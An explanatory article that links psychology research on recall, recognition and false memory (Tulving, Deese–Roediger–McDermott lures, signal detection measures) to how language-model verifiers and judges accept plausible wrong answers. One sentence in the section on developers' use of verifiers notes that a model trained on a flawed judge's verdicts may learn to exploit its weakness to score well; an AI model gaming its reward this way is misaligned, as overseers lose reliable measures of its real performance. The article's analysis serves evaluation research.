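# Recognition, recall and lures: when model verifiers accept plausible wrong answers

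## What recall, recognition and verification are, and how their errors are counted

Recall is producing an answer from memory. Recognition is judging whether a given answer is right. People usually find recognition easier. For example, a student who cannot name the author of a novel will often pick the name off a list. But recognition also has its own kind of error, which is accepting a wrong answer that seems familiar. Psychologists call a wrong item that resembles the right one a lure.

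AI developers rely on a similar asymmetry. One language model, the generator, writes candidate answers, and another, the verifier, judges them. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built an early system of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They justified it partly by saying that verification is "a simpler task than generation in general". If so, developers can get better answers from a model by having it write many and keeping the ones the verifier rates highly. How well this works depends on which wrong answers the verifier also rates highly.

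### One fact, three tests

A teacher can test whether a pupil knows the capital of Australia in three ways. She can ask for the name, so the pupil has to come up with "Canberra" unaided. She can ask "Is it Canberra?" and take a yes or a no. Or she can offer a choice of Canberra, Oslo, Lima and Nairobi. A pupil who knows only that Canberra is in Australia will get the multiple-choice question right.

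Now suppose the teacher replaces Oslo, Lima and Nairobi with Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The right answer is still Canberra, but the same pupil is now guessing. Sydney is a lure, because it resembles the right answer in the respect this pupil relies on. Oslo is an unrelated distractor, a wrong answer with no special resemblance to the right one. The yes/no check hides the same problem, because a pupil who says yes to Canberra might also have said yes to Sydney, and the teacher won't know unless she asks about Sydney. Whether something is a lure depends on the judge as well as the answer. Sydney would not tempt a pupil who goes by whether the national parliament sits in a city.

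Language models show the same dependence on format. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on hard competition mathematics problems in all three ways. It got about 52% right when asked outright, and about 50% when it saw each option separately and had to accept the right one and reject every wrong one. The totals were close, but the model did not get the same questions right in both formats. The study used Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, to compare results with the true grades of the answers the model gave without options. The option-by-option results scored only 0.43, and ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26. Of the disagreements, 85% were questions the model got right with the options in view and wrong without them.

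The options in a multiple-choice question contain a good deal of information about which one is right. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, where chance is 25%. Adding wrong options does little to make such a test harder if they are easy to tell from right ones. MMLU-Pro, which was meant to be harder than MMLU, used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, bringing the total to as many as ten per question. The small model scored 41% on it, where chance is 10%.

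Some models gain more than others from seeing answer options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put the same 150 news questions to six models with five options and with none, and found a gap of about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22% for GPT-4o-mini. The ranking of the six models did not change. But Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models on science and general-knowledge questions and found that rankings changed quite a bit, so a recognition test may not put models in the right order.

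People can often predict which wrong options will mislead a model. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models represent the past. Its question writers marked the distractors they thought strongest, and a model gave the marked distractor more probability than the true answer about two-thirds of the time.

### Kinds of verifier

An outcome reward model is trained to read a problem and a complete solution and estimate the probability that the solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues trained one on grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from one model, labeled each solution by whether it ended on the right number, and trained a second model to predict the label. Because the labels ignore the reasoning, a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is labeled correct.

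A process reward model, or scorer of steps, rates each line of the working. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model to predict the labels. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right, so ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60. To get more from the labelling, they concentrated on "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their best scorer at the time rated highly even though the final answer was wrong, and this is nearly a working definition of a lure for a verifier.

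In *ScalePRM* (2025), the final-answer scorer is given a problem and its solution, asked "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and replies with one word, while the step scorer judges each step and then the whole solution. A model can be good at one task and poor at the other. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats the two abilities as separate properties and recommends reporting a step-level score alongside final-answer accuracy.

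A prompted judge is a general language model with grading instructions but no special training in grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three ways to use one: ask which of two answers is better, ask for a score on a single answer, or supply a reference solution and ask for a grade against it. On open-ended conversation, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It did worse on mathematics, passing a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials in a small test. In one example, it could solve the problem when the researchers asked it separately. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

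A checker that holds a reference answer has an easier job because it only has to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Chandak and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached a π of 0.72 against the true grades when it judged without a reference and 0.98 when it had one. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and a reference reached 0.97. Having a reference therefore mattered far more than the size of the judge, at least for questions with a single right answer. A reference helps less when many different answers are right. If the task is to give a graph that contains a cycle, for example, looking for the cycle is simpler than comparing the graph with a reference graph.

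The reference checker can also be a plain program, and programs tend to reject right answers rather than accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports one comparison on the MATH-500 problem set. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A string-matching rule may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", but persuasive wording doesn't affect its verdict. Lures are mainly a worry for verifiers that work without a reference, which developers need when nobody knows the answer yet.

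### Where developers use them

Developers use verifiers to filter samples, to supply the reward in training, and to grade tests. Filtering usually means generating many answers and returning the one the verifier scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues did this with 100 samples per problem and found the gain comparable to making the generator 30 times larger. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the same method raised a model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 71.5% to 90.0%.

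In training, the generator writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the verifier gives each one a reward, typically 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used one verifier for both training and filtering. They trained it to score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarded a proof-writing model with those scores, and then had the resulting model choose among its own candidate proofs on competition problems. They built the verifier because models trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws.

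Using verifiers to grade tests overlaps with using them in training. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same kinds of verifier to compute rewards and to assess the finished model, including a judge that sees the true answer. If the judge has a weakness, a model trained on its verdicts may learn to exploit it and then score well on the final test by doing so. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* calls this a circular test and recommends a different judge for the final grading. The selective-prediction paper also used two judges from other model families to re-grade some of the answers.

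### Hits and false acceptances

Two rates are needed to describe a verifier, because a verifier that accepts everything never rejects a right answer but also accepts every wrong one. The hit rate, or true positive rate, is the share of right candidates the verifier accepts. The false acceptance rate, or false positive rate, is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. One minus the hit rate is the false negative rate (the share of right candidates rejected), and one minus the false acceptance rate is the true negative rate (the share of wrong candidates rejected).

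The hit rate and the false acceptance rate both rise when a judge becomes more generous, so it is hard to tell a generous judge from a perceptive one. Signal detection theory measures generosity and perceptiveness separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the version that psychologists use. In this model, each candidate produces a value on an internal scale, such as how familiar a word feels or how correct a solution looks. Right candidates score higher on average, but the values scatter and the two groups overlap. The judge says yes whenever the value exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises both hits and false acceptances. Hits can rise while false acceptances fall only if the two groups move further apart.

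The distance between the groups is d′ (say "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell right from wrong. A second measure, c, is minus the average of the same two z values and gives the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the groups. A negative c means a lean towards yes. The language-model verifier on MATH-500, with hits at 83.8% and false acceptances at 33.6%, has a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.3, so it separates right answers from wrong ones moderately well and leans towards accepting.

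### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, each kind of candidate has a standard deviation of 1 on the scale. Unrelated distractors average 0, lures 1.0 and right answers 1.5, and the judge accepts anything above 1.0. It accepts about 16% of unrelated distractors, 50% of lures and 69% of right answers. The lure effect, which is how much more often the judge accepts lures than unrelated distractors, is 34 percentage points. d′ is 1.5 between right answers and unrelated distractors, and 0.5 between right answers and lures.

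Moving the criterion changes all of the acceptance rates and neither d′:

| Criterion | Unrelated distractors accepted | Lures accepted | Right answers accepted | Lure effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 84% | 38 points |
| 1.0 | 16% | 50% | 69% | 34 points |
| 2.0 | 2% | 16% | 31% | 14 points |

A stricter judge can reduce the share of lures it accepts to 16%, but it then rejects more than two-thirds of the right answers. The lure effect, measured in percentage points, also shrinks, although the judge is no better at telling lures from right answers.

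In a choice between two options, the judge uses no criterion. It picks whichever candidate scores higher, and errs when that is the wrong one. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, so accuracy is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the curve back into a proportion. The judge is right about 86% of the time against an unrelated distractor and about 64% against a lure, so testing it only on unrelated distractors would make it seem much better than it is.

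For filtering, the measure that matters is the share of accepted answers that are right, which depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose one candidate in ten is right and the judge's criterion is 1.0. About a third of the answers the judge accepts are right if the wrong candidates are unrelated distractors, compared with about 13% if they are lures.

The arithmetic assumes that the groups are bell-shaped and have equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal-spread assumption as particularly suspect, and researchers can test it with graded ratings but not with yes/no verdicts. If the spreads differ, d′ changes as the criterion moves. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, works like a criterion when models answer factual questions. It found that temperature shifts both the criterion and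 d′, so developers cannot use it to adjust strictness alone.

A change in c can also have more than one explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without a short justification attached. Justifications raised the average false acceptance rate from 57.6% to 70.3% and the hit rate from 76.7% to 87.4%. On average c fell by 0.39, while d′ showed no clear change. Cai and colleagues describe this as a lower threshold for acceptance, but the verdicts would be the same if the threshold had not moved and every answer, right or wrong, had looked 0.39 better to the judges. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the rise in acceptances.

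### The question, and a warning about "false alarms"

Do learned verifiers show a lure effect, what mechanism produces it, and does optimisation enlarge it? Optimisation here means any process that favours answers the verifier scores highly, either by selecting among samples or by training the generator. A high false acceptance rate alone does not show that the effect exists. The 33.6% on MATH-500, for example, might come from a judge that is lax about all wrong answers. To show a lure effect, researchers also need the same judge's acceptance rate for unrelated wrong answers.

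"Enlarge" is also ambiguous, because optimisation might produce lures that the verifier scores closer to right answers, or just more lures. In the worked example, if lures went from 5% to 50% of the wrong candidates, the overall false acceptance rate would rise from about 18% to about 33%, even if the verifier and the individual lures stayed the same.

Studies define a "false alarm" differently. Cai and colleagues use the term for accepting a wrong answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which had five models audit restaurant recommendations, counts catching an error as a hit and rejecting correct work as a false alarm. It reports that false alarms in the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96% as the assistant's account of how it had checked the recommendation became more detailed. In the terms above, that model's hit rate, the share of correct recommendations it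 accepted, fell from 42% to 4%. Across all five models the false acceptance rate stayed below 1%, though the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible. The sign of c is also reversed, so a more negative value means readier acceptance in Cai and colleagues' study but readier rejection in *Beyond Accuracy*.

"False positive" is a little safer. Gupta and Joshi use it for rewarding an incorrect response, and Shao and colleagues use it for accepting a faulty proof. Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues, however, apply it to solutions that reach the right final answer by bad reasoning, which is an error in the marking scheme that occurs before a verifier is involved. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether such a solution is wrong depends on whether the designer cares about the answer or the argument. From here on, the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates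 that a judge accepts, whatever a study calls it.

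## Why people usually recognise more than they can recall

Psychologists have a simple explanation, generate-then-recognise theory, for why people usually find recognition easier than recall. But from the late 1960s they also found cases where people recall words they fail to recognise.

### Search, then check

Koriat (2000) quotes someone's account of trying to remember a street name. The writer first thought of Cellier, a friend's surname, then of the friend's first name, Emil, and then of Emil's wife, Hilda. The writer knew at once that Hilda was the name of the street.

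According to generate-then-recognise theory, all recall works roughly by searching memory for candidates, checking each one, and reporting those that pass. In a recognition test, the experimenter supplies the candidate, so people only have to check it. Walter Kintsch developed one version of the theory in the early 1970s, and John Anderson and Gordon Bower developed another. In Anderson and Bower's version, a word reminds people of the contexts in which they have met it, and they say yes if one of those contexts seems to be the list they studied.

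Written as probabilities, the theory is:

P(recall) = P(generate) × P(recognise)

P(recognise) is the chance that a studied word passes the check once it has come to mind. Suppose someone studies 20 words, has a 50% chance of thinking of each one during the test, and an 80% chance of recognising it. They will recall about 8 words and recognise about 16. Because P(generate) can't be more than 1, recall can never exceed recognition. The theory also makes the stricter prediction that anyone who recalls a word should recognise it when an experimenter shows it to them, because they already recognised it when they recalled it.

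If searching and checking are separate steps, it should be possible to improve one without changing the other. *Relational and Item-Specific Influences on Generate-Recognize Processes in Recall* reports evidence of this. Unscrambling anagrams of the words during study improved people's checking but had no significant effect on their search, while sorting the words into categories improved their search.

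In Tversky (1973), *Encoding Processes in Recognition and Recall*, people who studied pictures with words did better on whichever test they had been told to expect, recognition or recall. Connecting the details within each item helped them recognise it later, while linking the items to one another helped them recall the list. Since the two tests call for different preparation, recognition isn't simply recall with a step removed.

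### Words that people recall but do not recognise

Endel Tulving, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, tested the strict prediction in *When is recall higher than recognition?* (1968). He had 16 students study 48 pairs, such as tooth–ache and air–port, until they had twice gone through the whole list without a mistake, giving the second word of each pair when shown the first. He then gave them a sheet of 96 words, half of which were the second words from the pairs, and asked them to tick those words, with no time limit. On average, they missed 4.6 of the 48.

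Some of those misses may have been due to caution. The students ticked fewer than one new word each on average, which gives a c of about +0.4, a bias towards answering no. Students more willing to answer yes might have ticked some of the words that these students missed.

Caution is a less convincing explanation of what Tulving and Donald Thomson found in 1973, because the gap was much larger. Their procedure, which *Encoding specificity revisited* describes and partly repeats, had four steps:

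1. Participants studied words in capitals, each next to a weakly related word, such as whisky–WATER. The experimenters told them that the neighbouring word might help them later.
2. Participants saw a new word, such as lake, that had a strong link to WATER but suggested a different sense of it. They wrote down six words that it brought to mind, and "water" was often among them.
3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they remembered studying.
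4. They saw whisky again and tried to recall the word that went with it.

Participants circled only 24% of the studied words that they had written down, but they recalled 63% of the studied words when given the original neighbours. The two percentages have different bases, since the 24% covers only the studied words that people happened to generate. But if people recalled those words at the same 63% rate, they recalled at least 39 of every 100 after failing to recognise them.

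This was hard to explain with generate-then-recognise theory. In steps 2 and 3, people did on paper what the theory says they do in their heads, and they did it badly, yet they then recalled the words.

Tulving proposed that people store a word together with how they understood it at the time, so a cue helps only if it matches what they stored. He called this encoding specificity. Someone who studies "water" next to "whisky" stores it as something to drink, so "lake" is a poor cue for remembering it. Even the word "water" is a poor cue when it appears in a list of words related to lakes.

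Thomson and Tulving recount that a reviewer of earlier work objected vehemently to the suggestion that a strong associate might fail as a cue. In their own experiments, published in 1970, people who had studied words alongside weak associates recalled many more of the words when they saw those associates again. Strong associates that were absent during study did not help in this way.

Encoding specificity ought to predict which words people will fail to recognise. In the 1973 data, participants recognised CUT, BUG and QUEEN more than half the time, but nobody recognised COLD, LIGHT or WATER, although between 13 and 21 people had generated each one. *Encoding specificity revisited* tested whether a mismatch in meaning could explain this difference. Its 60 participants studied a word such as WOMAN beside a word that was similar (milkmaid), contrasting (groom) or unrelated (floor). They later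 generated the studied word from a similar cue (female) or a contrasting one (man). The table gives the share of generated words that they recognised.

| Neighbour during study | Generated from a similar cue | Generated from a contrasting cue |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 46% | 46% |
| Contrasting | 32% | 53% |
| Unrelated | 27% | 36% |

The study concludes that recognition depends both on the match and on how much meaning people attach to a word when they study it. Generating words from a contrasting cue did not hurt performance on those studied with a similar neighbour, although it should have if only the match mattered. People also did poorly with words studied next to an unrelated neighbour.

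### A reply from the theory's side

Generate-then-recognise theory is compatible with these results if people check for a meaning rather than a string of letters. Someone who thinks of "water" because of "lake" may be checking whether they studied "water" in the sense of water to swim in, which they didn't. Lynne Reder, John Anderson and Robert Bjork made a similar argument in 1974. On this view, recognition failure should disappear for words with only one meaning.

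Famous surnames can be used to test recognition and recall without having people study them first. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, asked 54 people which surnames on a list belonged to famous people, and then gave them cues to recall the same names. They had failed to recognise 53.4% of the names they recalled. This can happen with a name like Cooper, which on its own could be anyone's. Many people will supply it when given "James Fenimore" as a cue.

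In a later experiment with 24 people, Muter separated common surnames like Cooper from ones like Kierkegaard that bring only one person to mind. With the common names, people showed the usual failures to recognise names they could recall. With the unique names, they had failed to recognise only 1.4% of those they recalled. Names like Kierkegaard are also easier to recognise as famous, which leaves less room for failure, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. It suggests that people fail to recognise a word they can recall mainly when the word has several possible meanings and they check the wrong meaning.

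### How closely recall and recognition go together

In 1975 Tulving and Sandor Wiseman compared results from many such experiments and found that they fell close to a single curve. Write P(Rn) for the share of all the words that people recognise, and P(Rn | Rc) for the share they recognise among the words they later recall. The Tulving–Wiseman function is:

P(Rn | Rc) = P(Rn) + 0.5 × [P(Rn) − P(Rn)²]

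If people recognise half of all the words, the function gives a recognition rate of 62.5% for the words they can recall, so they fail to recognise the other 37.5%. That rate would be 100% under the strict version of generate-then-recognise theory, and 50% if recognising a word had nothing to do with recalling it. The function is never more than 12.5 percentage points above the rate expected if the two were unrelated, and Tulving took this as a sign that recall and recognition involve largely separate acts of retrieval.

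Researchers dispute whether the curve shows anything about memory. Douglas Hintzman objected in 1992 that arithmetic forces many of the results close to it. Suppose people recall 63% of a set of words and recognise 24% of the set. If they recalled every word they recognised, recognised words would make up 38% of the words they recalled, which is the maximum possible. If recall and recognition were unrelated, the figure would be 24%. Any positive relation, weak or strong, must therefore give a figure between 24% and 38%, and the curve gives 33%. The objection is strongest when recall is well above recognition, as it was in the experiments that made recognition failure famous.

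Other researchers used a model in which strong storage tends to go with strong retrieval to derive a different equation that fits the data almost as well. Results also depart from the curve under some conditions, such as when people have stored the words weakly but get very good cues. The regularity is consistent enough to rule out the strict prediction for ordinary words, but several accounts of memory would produce it.

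### What the wrong options contribute

The size of the recognition advantage depends on the wrong options in the test as well as on the cues. Tulving's 1968 paper lists two standard explanations for the advantage. One, which he credits to Davis, Sutherland and Judd (1961) among others, is that a recognition test leaves people fewer alternatives to choose from. The other is that people need to remember less about an item to pick it out than to reproduce it. If an experiment equalises the number of alternatives and the amount people need to remember, he wrote, the two tests should give the same estimate of what people remember, and sometimes they do.

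An experiment in *Recognition vs. Recall* (Freund, Brelsford and Atkinson, 1969) shows how much test results can depend on the answers people choose among. Eleven Stanford students learned to pair nonsense syllables with the digits 1 to 9. In the recall test they saw a syllable and typed its digit, in effect choosing among nine answers. In the recognition test they saw the syllable with the right digit and one wrong digit, which the computer picked at random.

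Suppose a student remembers only that the answer is a high number, which is Freund and colleagues' example of partial knowledge. Say that "high" means 6 to 9 and the answer is 8. In the recall test, the student has to guess among four digits and is right 25% of the time. In the recognition test, the same knowledge is enough to choose 8 over 2 every time, but the student has to guess between 8 and 7 and is right half the time. If the wrong digit is random, the average is about 81%. If the screen showed all nine digits, a student with the same knowledge would be right 25% of the time, as in recall.

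The students' raw scores were higher in recognition, as one would expect with two options instead of nine. The researchers therefore corrected for guessing, with a standard formula in which p is the share correct and N is the number of options:

corrected score = p − (1 − p) / (N − 1)

Freund and colleagues found that recognition came out ahead of recall after the standard correction for guessing, but behind it when they converted the same scores to d′. In their example, a recognition score of 80% with two options and a recall score of 60% with nine become 60% and 55% after the standard correction, while the corresponding d′ values are 1.19 and 1.70. Someone with a d′ of 1.70 would be right about 89% of the time when choosing between two options, which is better than the 80% scored in recognition. Freund and colleagues concluded that asking which test people do better on is meaningless until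 the researcher has chosen a correction and defended it.

They also mixed the two tests for some pairs, so students didn't know while studying which one was coming. This made no difference to either score. Tversky's participants benefited from knowing, but they were studying pictures with words, which gave them more to attend to than a syllable and a digit. At least for the simpler material, the gap arose at the test and not during study. Correct recognition answers took about a tenth of a second longer than correct recall answers.

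The random digits in this experiment were mostly easy to tell from the right one. Distractors that are more similar to the right answer make a recognition test harder and can also cause false recognition, where people are sure they have encountered something that is new to them. Bahrick and Bahrick (1964), among others, had already reported higher scores for recall than for recognition. Tulving suspected that their participants had not had enough time on the recognition items, so he set no time limit in his own test.

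### Knowing without retrieving

People often feel they know something they can't recall. Research on both people and language models discusses two versions of this. The milder one is the feeling of knowing, which Hart studied in 1965. Researchers usually ask people questions, have them say whether they would recognise the answers they couldn't give, and then test them with multiple choice.

People's predictions of which answers they will recognise are reliably better than chance but far from perfect, for materials ranging from word definitions to capital cities and the names of acquaintances (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984). Part of the error comes from the test, which is harder when the wrong options are similar to the right one. A pupil who feels that she knows the capital of Australia is more likely to pick Canberra when the other options are Oslo and Lima than when they are Sydney and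 Melbourne.

In a tip-of-the-tongue state the feeling is stronger, and the person feels close to recalling the word. *Isolating Partial Recollection as a Distinct Entity in Recognition Memory* gives the example of someone who can describe Natalie Portman's part in the film *Black Swan* but can't come up with her name. Roger Brown and David McNeill brought on such states in the 1960s by reading out definitions of rare words, and found that people could often give the first letter or the number of syllables of a word they couldn't produce. Generate-then-recognise theory explains such cases well, since the search has failed but the check would probably succeed. A failed search can also leave a person with partial knowledge, which may be enough to pick the word from a list if the other words start with different letters.

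### When recognition is easier

Tulving wrote that recall could beat recognition only when the two tests offer different cues. He expected that showing "tooth" next to "ache" would have brought recognition up to at least the level of recall. Freund and colleagues' results fit this. Their students saw the syllable in both tests, and from the fourth trial on, a student who recalled a digit almost always recognised it on the next trial, although the students had also seen the right answer again in between.

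The human evidence therefore supports the claim that people recognise more than they recall when the candidate comes with the cues they learned it with and they remember enough to rule out the wrong options. If either condition fails, the advantage can shrink or reverse. Experiments on human memory do not establish Cobbe and colleagues' premise that verification is simpler than generation "in general", though it may still hold for mathematics, where a judge can work through a solution instead of relying on memory.

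## Why people accept distractors that seem familiar

In the 1950s James Deese, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, read lists of related words to students and asked them to recall as many as they could. After a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", people often recall "sleep", a lure that is not on the list but shares its theme. With Deese's most effective list, 44% of students recalled the lure. His 1959 paper attracted little attention until the 1990s, when Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott repeated the experiment and added a recognition test.

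### The missing theme word

In the first of two experiments that Roediger and McDermott published in 1995, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words. The words in each list were all associated with a theme word that was not on the list. After each list, the students wrote down the words they remembered. They recalled 65% of the studied words and 40% of the theme words. They then took a recognition test of 42 words, rating each from 1 (sure it was new) to 4 (sure it was old). In the table, a rating of 3 or 4 counts as acceptance.

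| Kind of word | Accepted | Rated "sure it was old" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 86% | 75% | 3.6 |
| Theme word, not studied | 84% | 58% | 3.3 |
| Weakly related, not studied | 21% | 4% | 1.8 |
| Unrelated, not studied | 2% | 0% | 1.2 |

The lure effect was 82 percentage points. The students accepted theme words almost as often as words they had heard, though they were less often sure of them. The recall test might explain some of this, since a student who had written down "sleep" a few minutes earlier could have recognised it from her own answer sheet.

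The second experiment tested this. Thirty students heard 16 lists of 15 words, and did a recall test after half of the lists and arithmetic after the other half. In the recall tests they produced 55% of the theme words. The recognition test also included words from eight lists they had not heard. Whenever the students accepted a word, they said whether they remembered hearing it or just knew that it had been on a list.

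| List | List words accepted | List words "remembered" | Theme words accepted | Theme words "remembered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard, then recalled | 79% | 57% | 81% | 58% |
| Heard, then arithmetic | 65% | 41% | 72% | 38% |
| Not heard | 11% | 2% | 16% | 3% |

Recalling a list made students more likely to accept its theme word, but the lure effect was 56 points even without recall. For the lists that students had recalled, d′ was about 2.0 between the words they had heard and list words they hadn't, and roughly zero between the words they had heard and the theme words. A stricter criterion would not have helped them, because they would have rejected the words they had heard about as often as the theme words.

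In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists and found that some produced false memories much more often than others, although they had chosen every list for that purpose. The procedure is easy to run, and researchers have since tried it on children, amnesic patients and language models.

People must retain something about a list to falsely recognise a word related to it. Amnesic patients accept fewer theme words than other people do, and *The Neuropsychology of Memory Illusions* (1996) attributes this to a failure to retain the information that would make a theme word seem familiar. But people don't need to remember the individual words. When experimenters showed lists at 20 milliseconds a word, people still falsely recognised related words, even when they could not tell the studied words from unrelated new ones.

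### Familiarity and recollection

One explanation is that people take the theme word's familiarity as evidence that they heard it. The psychologist George Mandler gave the example of seeing your butcher on a bus and being sure you know him, but not remembering where from. Psychologists use "familiarity" for this sense of having met something before, which can be weak or strong, and "recollection" for retrieving the details of the occasion. *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, 2002) reviews 30 years of research on the difference.

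In Andrew Yonelinas's own model, recollection succeeds with probability R. If it fails, people fall back on familiarity, and accept a word if it is familiar enough to pass their criterion:

P(accept a studied word) = R + (1 − R) × P(a studied word is familiar enough)

P(accept a new word) = P(a new word is familiar enough)

Suppose R is 0.4 and the person is so strict that familiarity alone is almost never enough for her to accept a word. She will still accept about 40% of the studied words and almost none of the new ones. Someone who relied only on familiarity, with a d′ of 1, would accept about 2% of studied words at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. Researchers can look for this pattern by asking people how confident they are and plotting hits against false acceptances at each confidence level. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, report that the curves usually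 have extra hits at the strict end.

Other psychologists, including John Wixted, think recollection and familiarity may just be strong and weak memory on a single scale. A single scale can also produce lopsided curves if studied words vary more in strength than new ones, as they would if people paid more attention to some words than to others. The curves alone therefore don't show which view is right.

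Yonelinas and colleagues rely more on cases where a change in the test affects one ability but not the other. When people must answer very quickly, they become much worse at saying where or with what they studied a word, but less so at saying whether they studied it. Over short delays, memory for whether they studied the word fades faster than memory for where or with what they studied it. Yonelinas (1995), in *Dissociating Recollection and Familiarity in Recognition Memory*, found that studying a longer list interfered with recollection but left familiarity intact.

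Pratte and Rouder (2012) tested whether recollection and familiarity vary separately, using confidence ratings in three experiments with changes chosen to affect the two processes as differently as possible. Their estimates of recollection and familiarity rose and fell together, and they concluded that a single process was the simpler explanation. Yonelinas and colleagues accept that some changes affect both processes alike, but argue that a single-process theory can't easily explain the changes that affect them differently.

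People's reports about their own memories are weaker evidence. Roediger and McDermott expected students to "know" the theme words without "remembering" them, but when students accepted the theme word of a list they had recalled, they said they remembered hearing it 72% of the time. So either recollection can be false too, or "remember" judgements do not measure recollection. In *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, Schwartz and Cleary (2025) argue that the process behind a feeling may differ from the process behind the answer. They cite a review of 899 studies that used remember/know judgements, in which 95% of the studies tested two-process theories and very few investigated what produces the feeling.

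### What makes the theme word familiar

Nobody read out "sleep", so its familiarity needs explaining. In fuzzy-trace theory, which Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed, people store a verbatim trace of a list's exact words and a gist trace of its general meaning. "Sleep" has no verbatim trace but matches the gist very well. People lose verbatim traces faster, which would explain why they keep accepting theme words for weeks or months while forgetting the words they studied. The theory has more trouble explaining errors that appear within seconds. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* points out that verbatim traces should still be strong after three or four seconds, so people should be able to use them to reject the theme word.

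Roediger and McDermott favoured a different explanation, activation-monitoring theory, which holds that hearing "bed", "rest" or "dream" also activates "sleep" in memory. By the end of the list, "sleep" may be as active as if someone had said it. When tested, people have to work out where that activation came from, and they accept the word if they fail to trace it to their own thoughts.

If this is right, the direction of the association should matter. In *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*, Beato and Arndt (2021) varied how readily the theme word brings the list words to mind, while holding the reverse association constant. This made no difference to false recognition, but across their lists, people accepted a theme word more often when the list words more readily brought it to mind.

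The two theories also make different predictions about lists with no common meaning. "Faucet", "London" and "jog" are barely related, but they lead to "water", "bridge" and "run", which all lead to "river". After studying such a list, people accept "river" more often than unrelated words. Tringali and Huff (2025), in *Critical lure source details are "correctly" attributed to both directly related and mediated lists*, take this as strong evidence for spreading activation, because the list has no gist to extract.

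Delayed tests provide evidence that gist plays a role. The word "right" is associated with "left" and "starboard" but also with "correct" and "wrong". Experimenters have grouped such words by meaning in some lists and alternated the meanings in others, making the theme harder to see. On an immediate test, people accepted the lure "right" equally often after both kinds of list. On a delayed test, they accepted it more often after the grouped lists, as one would expect if they were by then relying on gist. Association and gist may well both contribute, with gist mattering more as time passes.

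Activation may also explain why people "remember" words they never heard. Tringali and Huff describe an experiment in which participants heard half of each list in a man's voice and half in a woman's. When one half had much stronger links to the theme word, people tended to say they had heard the theme word in that half's voice. In Tringali and Huff's own study, 91 students saw each list in red or blue. When they falsely recognised a theme word, they gave the colour of its list more often than the other colour, even with lists like the one for "river". A person who asks for details to check a memory may therefore get details that belong to other words.

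### How an unstudied word can outscore the studied ones

In global-matching models, people compare a test word with everything they have stored and add up the similarities. These models need neither a gist trace nor activation during study. Douglas Hintzman developed a well-known one, MINERVA 2, in the 1980s. It represents a word as a row of features, each set to +1 or −1, or to 0 if the feature is missing. Every studied word leaves its own trace, a copy of its row, often with some features missing.

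The similarity between a test word P and stored trace i is:

Sᵢ = (sum over features j of Pⱼ × Tᵢⱼ) / Nᵢ

Here Tᵢⱼ is feature j of trace i, and Nᵢ counts the features that are not 0 in both the word and the trace. S is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for unrelated words. The model cubes each similarity, so that close matches count for much more than loose ones, and adds up the results:

familiarity = S₁³ + S₂³ + S₃³ + …

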